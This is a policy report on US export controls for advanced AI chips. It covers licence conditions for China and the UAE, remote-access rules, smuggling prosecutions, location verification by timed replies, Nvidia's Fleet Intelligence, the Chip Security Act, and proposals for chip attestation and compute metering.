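The volume cap limits the total computing power a company can ship to China to half of what it has shipped to American customers. A company that has shipped a million H200s to American customers since the chip's launch can therefore apply to send half a million to China. This allowance does not shrink when American data centres retire their H200s, because retired chips still count. If a smuggler's American front company bought 1,000 chips, supposedly for use in the United States, the legal allowance for China would rise by 500.

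Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimated the allowance at just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. The cap limits how much computing power China gains through legal sales, but it does not affect who uses the chips once they arrive.

### What the buyer must keep true

The remaining conditions concern the buyer's conduct, but the exporter certifies them. BIS would therefore have a weak case against an honest exporter whose buyer later changed its plans. It would also have difficulty acting against the buyer, which is in China.

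BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications by any method it thought appropriate. The rule sets no timetable for reports or visits after delivery, though BIS can add one to an individual licence. The written terms of McDonnell Douglas's 1994 machine-tool licences were stricter, requiring quarterly reports and allowing the company to inspect the machines anywhere.

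The certified list of remote customers can quickly go out of date. The exporter must tell BIS about any intended remote customer that is in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or has a parent company there. Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai names forty such customers, and the next month a forty-first rents some of the chips, using an ordinary company name and a business address. An inspector could find every chip in its rack and every door locked without learning about this customer. BIS would need the cloud company's billing records and a way to trace who owned the new customer.

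The conditions on trained models are harder still to check. A buyer that rents out its chips may not pass weights trained on them to undisclosed users, or give barred users remote access to the resulting models. Weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and anyone who holds them can copy them as easily as an encryption program. If a customer trained a chatbot on rented H200s and opened it to the public, someone would have to keep military users out. Blocking military internet addresses would be as easy to get round as it was for encryption downloads in 2000. It is also unclear how the condition on weights applies to Chinese developers that publish theirs for anyone to download, as many do.

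The legal limits on resale are firmer. BIS still presumes it will deny applications to transfer these chips within China or send them there from a third country (Covington 2026). A Chinese company that no longer needs its H200s therefore has almost no lawful way to sell them to another Chinese company. But officials could discover a breach only by counting the chips on site, and the Chinese government controls access.

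Tang and Tran expect enforcement inside China to be very difficult, because intermediaries can hide the real user and the Chinese state deliberately mixes civilian and military research. Buyers also depend fairly little on the seller after delivery. Unlike a Starlink terminal, which needs a live signal from SpaceX, a delivered H200 works without one from Nvidia, so a buyer who breaks the rules mostly risks losing the next order. Beijing is trying to make that loss matter less. It has reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also takes Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and has cautioned companies against buying foreign chips they do not strictly need.

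### Approved data centres in the Gulf

For large data centres in friendlier countries, BIS has mostly vetted the operator instead of each shipment. In October 2024 it extended the validated end-user programme, which had covered the Korean-owned chip plants in China, to data centres abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that operators first had to meet strict physical and cyber security standards.

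The United Arab Emirates (UAE) now has a more generous arrangement of its own. In May 2025 the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI, with plans for a 5-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would start with 1 gigawatt. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule in force since 10 July 2026, lets listed recipients there import advanced chips without a licence. They are:

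- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
- the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its cloud business Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. They can also ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Ordinary licence applications go to the Defense and Energy Departments as well.

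| Requirement in the UAE | When it is settled | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient is on the approved list | Before shipment | Shipping papers that name someone else |
| Every end user is on the list too | Must stay true | Chips at another company's site; contracts |
| No use or user that other export rules bar | Must stay true | Customer records, tips |
| No large-scale service to Chinese companies without a licence (since November 2026) | Must stay true | Billing records and the ownership of customers |
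| G42 and Core42 "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, or apply again | On the deadline | Ownership documents |

The deadline gives BIS the most influence. If G42 and Core42 do nothing and BIS issues no further notice, their approval expires automatically, without officials having to prove a breach. G42 would then need a licence for each new batch of chips, while most of the planned cluster may still be unbuilt. But expiry would not switch off the chips it already had. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that BIS did not define what becoming a US company involves. Moving a headquarters, selling shares to Americans and registering a firm in Delaware would be very different commitments.

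The list gives no addresses for G42 and Core42, so it does not tie their chips to a particular building. Some UAE companies had already set up their own security and anti-diversion systems to meet the terms of earlier licences, and BIS has an officer stationed in the country. BIS therefore has better access there than in China, but officials would still have to check customers as well as server racks.

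Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf states. For now, Saudi Arabia is among the countries for which exporters need a licence. The Commerce Department approved sales to the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, subject to security and reporting requirements.

### Renting a chip without moving it

A company that cannot buy AI chips can often rent access to them. Suppose a Chinese developer rents chips at a data centre in Malaysia. It sends its program and training data over the internet, the chips train the model, and the developer downloads the result. The chips never leave the data centre, so an inspector who visited afterwards would have good reason to rate the site favourably.

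US export law did little to stop a barred user from renting, as the case of AsiaSat's satellites had already shown. Under guidance that BIS (2026) issued on 31 May, an exporter needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China, even if its data centre was in another country. But a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers.

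BIS tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Under the EAR, knowing this includes being aware of a high probability that it will happen.

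The rule also applies to data centre operators after delivery. An operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence if it later starts renting enough of them to Chinese customers, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP, about 760 H200s. All the covered customers at one site are counted together, as are those at linked data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one site.

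A Chinese company could rent 7,000 H200s by taking 700 from each of ten unrelated data centres, all of which would stay below the threshold and need no licence. Training one large model this way would be awkward, because the chips must exchange data constantly and a network joining the sites might make them "linked". Running a finished model for thousands of customers is easier to split, since each request is a separate job.

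Tang and Tran reported the same worry before BIS wrote the rule. Experts they consulted thought the monitoring threshold would have to be about ten times lower if a customer could divide its work among ten clusters of chips. Cloud companies would then have to compare payments, identities and working hours across accounts, including those of many ordinary researchers and small firms.

Under an exception to the rule, operators need no licence to provide computing for "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to decide what to show people. The same chips can run a recommender and later train a different model. The data centre's operator may be able to tell the jobs apart, but BIS would depend on the operator's records, much as it once depended on the usage logs of exported supercomputers.

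Rented computing is in one respect easier to control than a delivered chip, because the operator already meters each customer for billing and can cut one off within minutes. SpaceX used the same kind of power against Russian terminals, but an operator may not want to use it against a paying customer. Cutting off a customer also has no effect on a model the customer has already downloaded. BIS can influence a Malaysian operator mainly through the operator's need for more American chips. It has also warned governments that they may face import restrictions or tighter licensing if they tolerate evasion.

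The November rule applies to exported chips, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control authority to cloud services. The House of Representatives had passed the bill by February 2026, when Tang and Tran described it as a possible basis for licensing foreign use of computers inside the United States. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so the rule may change.

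### How chips reach China without a licence

Prosecutors have mostly brought cases about chips exported without any licence. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, in which a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand before the chips were shipped.

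In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over American-made servers that had gone to China through a company in Southeast Asia, alleging that the scheme used dummy servers to pass audits. If that is true, an inspector who only counted the machines in a warehouse would have passed the site, but checking serial numbers on working machines would probably have exposed the dummies.

Questions about the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed arose in a similar way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers still in their boxes (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025 (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*,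 2026). US investigators suspect the company of diverting chips to China, and it denies wrongdoing.

A visit can reveal warning signs such as a refusal to open boxes, though a refusal does not prove diversion. Nvidia could respond only by refusing further sales, because its customer already owned the boxed servers.

At the same hearing Huang said for the first time in public that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", after Nvidia had long maintained that its best chips were not being diverted to China. One reason he gave is that Nvidia sells chips to manufacturers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies, so Nvidia may not know where a chip ends up. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he mentions new tracking software but concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling". His admission that smuggling happens is more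 credible than his explanation, because he had an interest in denying the problem and, once he admitted it, in presenting it as too large for Nvidia.

The number of smuggled chips is much less certain. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals, and reporters see only some of the paperwork. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because such estimates involve a lot of guesswork in extrapolating from known deals to unknown ones.

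At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the $160 million in the Texas case would have bought about 5,300 chips, less than 4 percent of the middle estimate for 2024. The periods differ and the price is approximate, but the known prosecutions probably cover a small part of the trade.

Many of these chips passed through countries where the seller did not need a licence, so no licence conditions applied. Until November 2026, an American exporter could generally send advanced chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, unless the buyer or its parent company was based in China or another embargoed country. The Biden administration had adopted a wider licensing requirement in January 2025, but BIS was not enforcing it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The new rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion.

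Officials can now write conditions into those sales, and a buyer like Megaspeed would have to apply before receiving its servers. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS will have to check the rest with its few overseas officers.

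## Can a chip prove where it is?

An inspector who visits a data centre in Malaysia learns where its chips were that day. Location verification would let officials check the chips' location remotely, as often as they liked. The leading method times a chip's replies to a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

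### Timing a reply

The test has three steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the reply took.

The signal had to go out and come back in that time, so

distance ≤ speed of light × time ÷ 2

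Suppose a chip is supposed to be in a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, and a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from it within 10 milliseconds. Light covers 3,000 km in that time, which must include the round trip, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because the fastest possible reply from there would take about 17 milliseconds.

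Light in an optical fibre moves at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and cables rarely run straight. An official who assumed signals travel at fibre speed could tighten the limit on a chip's distance from 1,500 km to 1,000 km. But microwave links and lasers between satellites carry signals at nearly full speed, so a smuggler could use them to make a chip look closer than it is. No equipment can do that if officials calculate the limit from the speed of light in a vacuum.

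Congestion, a poor connection or slow signing can only add time, so it can make a chip look farther away but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore much stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. An honest chip in Johor might take 20 milliseconds to reply on a busy network, which shows only that it is within 3,000 km and does not rule out Shenzhen. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, since one quick reply is enough. Signing time is harder to remove. If a chip needs 8 milliseconds to sign, the server cannot rule out that it is 1,200 km away, even if it is in the next room.

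Leaving a relay in Singapore would not help a smuggler. The relay would receive the random number quickly, but it would have to pass the number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which would delay the reply. The smuggler also cannot prepare signatures in advance without knowing the numbers.

Timed replies are much better at showing that a chip is outside China than that it is in a particular building. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 km from Singapore, so a server in Kuala Lumpur would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds to show that a chip there had not been moved to Singapore. At a site 150 km from the Chinese border, the limit for showing that a chip had not been moved to China would be 1 millisecond. GPS is more precise, but its signals are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Institute for AI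 Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that proposed timed replies in 2024, accepted the loss of precision for that reason. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS judged the method precise enough to help enforce export controls.

### What a fast reply leaves open

| What happens to the chip | Reply to the server in Singapore |
|---|---|
| It stays at the licensed site in Johor | Valid and fast |
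| Smugglers take it to Shenzhen and leave it connected | Valid but slow |
| Smugglers take it to Shenzhen and block the test | None |
| It sits in a warehouse, waiting for installation | None |
| The owner sells it to another company in Johor | Valid and fast |
| The owner rents it to a Chinese customer over the internet | Valid and fast |
| A thief copies its key to a computer in Singapore and takes the chip to Shenzhen | Valid and fast |

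Smugglers would be unlikely to let their chips answer the location test, so in practice officials would mostly look for chips that had stopped responding. Smugglers could easily block the test without disconnecting the chips from the internet, by using a firewall to discard the server's messages.

Chips that haven't been smuggled can also fail to answer a location test, because of repairs, storage or network faults. Suppose officials expect replies from 500,000 chips abroad, and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them and blocked the test. If 4 percent of the other 490,000 are offline at any time, 19,600 of those will also fail to reply, and about two thirds of the unresponsive chips will not have been smuggled. Officials could narrow the search by looking for large batches that stopped replying together, since ordinary faults tend to affect a few servers at a time.

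A reply also covers only the moment it arrives. If officials tested once a month, a chip could leave the day after a test and work in Shenzhen for four weeks before anyone noticed. The main advantage over a visit is that repeating the test takes little effort, because the server does it automatically.

A copied key is the most serious weakness because the false location records would look genuine. If each chip has its own key, a thief who extracts one can fake the location of only that chip. A design flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips would be much worse because it would let thieves do this for all of them, just as one free tool unlocked strong encryption in every copy of a browser.

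Finally, a fast reply is of little use unless someone knows where the chip is supposed to be. Chips often change hands several times before they reach a user, who may later move or sell them legally, so officials could not build an accurate list of where chips should be from licence applications alone.

### CSET's comparison of methods

The fullest public assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained their reasoning in an interview, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*

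The team compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and three electronic ways of locating a chip: GPS, timed replies, and topology, which infers a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

Most methods of checking a chip's location would fail against a dishonest owner. Someone can carry a chip back from China to Malaysia and post it to an examiner from there. Inventory software relies on reports from the owner's computers, which the owner can falsify. The owner can also route the chip's traffic through another country's network, and video can be staged.

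The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two remaining methods, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. That is a strong result, but all the scenarios came from the same model, so they test its inputs more than its structure. Timed replies also provide weaker proof of diversion, because a missing reply only gives officials grounds for suspicion, whereas an empty rack is evidence.

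CSET called the cost of timed replies "feasible but non-trivial". It expected them to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading the test. Feldgoise said that this expense would deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. The team also warned that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's serious shortcomings.

Leads are needed because chips have been smuggled. Feldgoise said that indictments and journalists had exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the size of the trade. One estimate he discussed with Tavenner is that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That estimate is as uncertain as those for 2024 alone.

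CSET's preferred system uses timed replies to find suspicious chips and inspectors to investigate them. This makes better use of inspectors than random visits. If the system flagged 200 sites a year, a pair of BIS agents making 25 checks a week could visit them all in eight weeks. If chips had moved from Malaysia to China, the agents would visit the Malaysian site where the chips should be, so they would need Malaysia's permission but not China's. They probably would not recover the chips, but they could find out which buyer had lost them and stop the next sale.

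CSET also recommended that BIS begin by letting companies choose any method that meets the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require one method or keep the choice open. A single body, possibly BIS, the chip designers or an independent organisation, would keep track of where each chip belongs, even if it changed hands several times. CSET wanted an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the servers, because a chip designer that ran them would be checking on its own customers. McDonnell Douglas had a similar conflict of interest over its diverted machine tools.

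### Where IAPS differs

IAPS has been more optimistic about cost. Its researchers estimated that the necessary change to the chips' firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. They thought the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is less than 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the whole of BIS in fiscal year 2027, but it does not cover the staff who would maintain the list of chips and investigate those that don't respond. That may partly explain why CSET sounds less optimistic.

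A trial on Nvidia's H100 chips used ordinary servers rented from Google, and Transformer describes it as successful. This suggests that a government might not need to build many servers of its own. The trial is weaker evidence about security, because a test with a cooperative owner does not show what a determined smuggler could do.

In the IAPS report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) looked for measures that BIS could put in place within about a year. Avellar proposes a combination similar to CSET's, with timed replies as the first check, but adds a middle step. If something looked wrong, an auditor could first direct a video tour of the site, so that officials could save visits for the riskiest cases. Avellar acknowledges that an owner could stage the tour or use AI to fake the pictures, and CSET's security test excludes video. Both positions are defensible,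 because a video call cannot rule out smuggling by a determined owner but might quickly settle the case of an honest operator whose network had failed.

Avellar also points out that timed replies reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers often take chips at that stage. Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher, told Transformer that shell companies in Malaysia or other third countries import chips legally, relabel them, send them to China and disappear. Such chips might never send a first reply. Officials would notice only if they had set a deadline for the buyer to install them, and by then the company might no longer exist.

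The report leaves open whether BIS, exporters or independent auditors should run the checks. Exporters could do so voluntarily or as a licence condition. BIS would accredit the auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. Avellar looks outside government because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, problems that even $450 million would not fully fix.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

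Nvidia has software that estimates where its chips are from the delay in their communication with Nvidia's servers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had been demonstrating it privately (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, republished by Free Malaysia Today, 2025). An Nvidia official said its estimates would be about as accurate as those of other internet-based services, which is usually enough to identify a country.

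Nvidia released the software in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, a free service for owners of its data-centre chips. The owner installs a small program on each server, which sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, including how busy the chips are, how much power they draw, their temperature, memory errors and the state of the links between them. Most owners would want these readings for maintenance. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the program only reads data and cannot change the server's settings, and that Nvidia published the program's source code so customers could inspect it.

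The service can also check a chip's signature to confirm that the chip is running approved firmware. At launch, this check worked only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H200, which the United States now allows into China, belongs to the older Hopper generation. So does the H100, and the successful trial on H100s suggests that the limit comes from the service rather than the hardware.

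On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. These are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia said the software would let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that its staff would keep visiting customers after delivery.

The new requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that would not let Nvidia open its boxes. Servers still in their boxes could not have sent readings, so Nvidia would have had a reason to ask questions without visiting. But the rule would not cover a distributor that calls itself something other than a cloud company. Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 and 2025.

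Buyers have some reason to cooperate. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia, said the company would install the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. Rudometkin was more worried that the new licensing rules would slow sales to honest customers who had already passed background checks.

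TechSpot notes that Nvidia's location software would let the company see its chips in a forbidden region but not switch them off, so it is a weaker control than a relocation lock. Nvidia can presumably refuse to sell more chips to a customer that removes the software, but that threat would matter mainly to a growing cloud company.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representative Bill Foster introduced a companion bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate bill required exporters to equip advanced AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" before export and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It gave them 180 days to comply.

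In early 2025 BIS offered some data-centre operators an authorisation on condition that they could show their chips had not left the approved country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS named timed replies as one acceptable method. The authorisation was part of a wider licensing rule that BIS did not enforce and later withdrew, so it provides no evidence of how such a condition would work.

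The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the bill in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main terms. The Commerce Secretary would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted a chip to a country of concern, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the law is enacted.

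The bill would let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism rather than require timed replies. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. The options include a company's own statement about where its chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. If the department accepted such statements without testing them, the law would add little to the written promises that exporters already collect.

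Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, and it also applies to BIS's own visits.

The industry has mostly opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, asked the House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and to review their technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

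Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia had taken a different view in private, and that its representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster cosponsors the bill and has an obvious interest in saying it would work. But less than three weeks later Nvidia required location software for some of its overseas customers, which makes the account easier to believe.

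The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible". Nvidia estimates the location of cooperative customers' chips, so that is clearly possible. Nobody has publicly shown that the same system would withstand a well-funded owner who physically possesses the chips. Supporters can reasonably answer that the test need not be unbeatable, as long as smugglers must spend money or effort to evade it.

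The bill's sponsors want to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always enacts. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (3 December 2026) reported, quoting Politico, that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. This improves the prospects for chip legislation, though the report does not name each bill. The Chip Security Act was not yet law. Mark Dalton, in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), complains that attaching it to the defence bill has inhibited debate. Foster already plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

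### China's objections and Nvidia's sales

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible hidden functions in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in the United States for tracking features in exported chips. Transformer also linked the Chinese questions to the Chip Security Act, though the bill had not passed and would not have applied to chips already sold.

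Nvidia denied the suspicion. It said its chips contained no "kill switches", which would let someone disable them remotely, and no backdoors, which would give outsiders secret access. It argued that building in either would be a bad idea. In December 2025, when it described the new monitoring software, Nvidia repeated the denial, added that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, and stressed that the service was optional. The service has since become compulsory for some customers.

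Timed replies do not need a kill switch or a backdoor. The chip only has to sign a number, which reveals its identity and a rough limit on its distance but not the data it is processing. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for the bill, slightly overstates the bill's protection by claiming that it forbids such mechanisms. The sentence it quotes says only that the law may not be read as requiring one that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

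The effect of a tracking requirement on sales is hard to separate from China's wish to replace American chips. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, a personal newsletter, cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting to go to the mainland. Beijing had let some in, with several large internet companies each receiving about 10,000, but had not approved large-scale imports. No American law required location tracking in those chips, so a tracking requirement cannot have held them up, though general distrust of American hardware may have contributed.

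Timed replies would also add little control over chips sold legally in China. A server in Shanghai could confirm that an H200 was near the licensed site, but it would record much the same reply time if the owner passed the chip to a military institute across the city. The test is useful mainly for chips sold to other countries. If one were moved to China, its reply would be too slow, and a missing reply would give officials a reason to visit the licensed site.

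Buyers in those countries may have their own objections. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American leadership in AI. A government that dislikes a foreign company monitoring its data centres might prefer chips from Huawei. On the same programme, Feldgoise expected trackers to make smuggling less attractive. Huawei's chips are well behind Nvidia's in quality and quantity for now, so most buyers outside China would probably accept the test to get the better chip. They would have less reason to do so if that gap closed.

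## Can a chip prove what it was used for?

A chip answers a location test by signing a random number with a key in its hardware. It can use the same key to sign a statement about itself, such as which firmware it is running. This signed statement is called an attestation, and a distant official can check the signature without trusting the chip's owner. Current AI chips can attest to the software that operates them. Researchers want future chips to attest to what they have computed and how much, which could help with the conditions that officials found hardest to check on machine tools and supercomputers.

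### How attestation works

Chipmakers built attestation mainly for customers who rent computers they cannot see. A hospital that analyses patient records on a cloud company's chips, for instance, may want evidence that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their software. A developer set out most of the process for Nvidia's chips in a forum post, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*:

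1. At the factory, Nvidia builds a private key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. The chip's security processor measures the firmware and the driver, which is the software that other programs use to operate the chip. A measurement is a hash, a short code that a fixed formula calculates from the software. Changing a single character of the software produces a completely different hash.
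3. The verifier, the party checking the chip, sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, and checks that Nvidia has not withdrawn the certificate.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with those of approved software.

The random number prevents the owner from sending a report that the chip signed before someone changed the software. For the final comparison, Nvidia publishes signed lists of the correct values, which its *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements.

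According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the verifier learns the driver and firmware versions, whether the random number matched, and whether the measurements matched. A good result from an H200 in Johor would show that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved software had just replied. It would not show whether the chip was training a chatbot, ranking adverts or modelling a missile, because all three can run on the same driver.

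### What today's chips support

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists attestation for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. Attestation comes with confidential computing, which keeps a customer's program and data secret from the machine's owner while the chip works on them. The H200, a Hopper chip, can already sign attestation reports, but BIS's January 2026 rule does not require Chinese buyers to supply them.

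In 2025, confidential computing on Nvidia's chips still worked only within a single server, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Nvidia has since extended it to a whole rack of 72 Rubin chips, at close to normal speed. The largest training runs use many thousands of chips, so a verifier would still have to combine reports from many racks.

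An auditor needs a longer record to find out which program ran. Petrie and Aarne describe a method from the company EQTY Lab, in which keys in the server's main processor and its AI chips sign a record of the software first loaded. A temporary key signs each program and dataset that the owner loads afterwards. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures, and the owner cannot easily substitute a different program later.

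This is an improvement on the supercomputer job logs of the 1980s, which administrators could usually edit, but someone still has to understand the program. Nvidia can publish golden measurements for its driver because thousands of customers use the same one, whereas developers write their own training programs and may change them daily. The owner can also run other work without recording it, and to notice that, an auditor would need to know the total amount of computing the chips had done.

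### Counting operations

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Avellar gives the formula that a cloud company could use:

operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

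Running 2,600 H200s at half their peak speed for 90 days would take about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A cloud company can already work out a customer's total from its billing records, and Avellar suggests that providers report these totals twice a year. Officials would have to trust companies to report honestly, so several researchers have proposed building a meter into the chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three designs. The cheapest would use the fault-finding counters already in Nvidia's H100, but Ansari considers this design the weakest against a dishonest owner. Another would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. Ansari thinks this estimate leaves too little room for protection against tampering.

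The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes routing all data into and out of the AI chip through a separate "guarantee processor". A sealed enclosure would hold the chip and the processor, and would erase the secret keys if anyone tried to open it. The guarantee processor would sign a receipt for each piece of work and send it with the result. If three chips contributed to one result, the next guarantee processor could add their totals and sign a single receipt for the sum. The developer could then show an inspector a signed statement that a model took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, without giving the exact number.

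Receipts could also help show what the chips had not done. Suppose the chips in a data centre could have done at most 10<sup>25</sup> operations in three months, and signed receipts account for 95 percent of that as small jobs, simulations or idle time. Any undeclared training run there could have used at most the other 5 percent, or 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

Nobody has built this system in full. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which would be only one of the inputs, and Ansari found no working prototype of an on-chip meter in April 2026. Petrie and Aarne suggest a target of ordinarily adding no more than 1 or 2 percent to costs for the equipment. Any enclosure must also let the AI chip's heat escape. They estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older ones in the most advanced AI development between 3.7 and 7.9 years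 after a chipmaker started work. Replacing the network cards in existing servers might be quicker, since much of the traffic between servers already passes through them.

### Records that an inspector can partly recompute

A count shows the size of a run but not what the developer trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check both. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model trained with about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

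At random moments, the chip's firmware would store a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask for the transcript that led to each one. A developer who had secretly trained a large model would have to produce its transcript or invent another that led to exactly the same hashes, which Shavit thought would be very difficult. Shavit left open the problem of reliably detecting false transcripts.

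Inspectors could not check a transcript by repeating the whole run, because that would take as much computation as the original. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for verifying training, gives as another reason that two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting points produce different, equally valid models. But if the developer has committed to a starting state and a sequence of data, an inspector can repeat a few steps and should get the same result, apart from small rounding differences.

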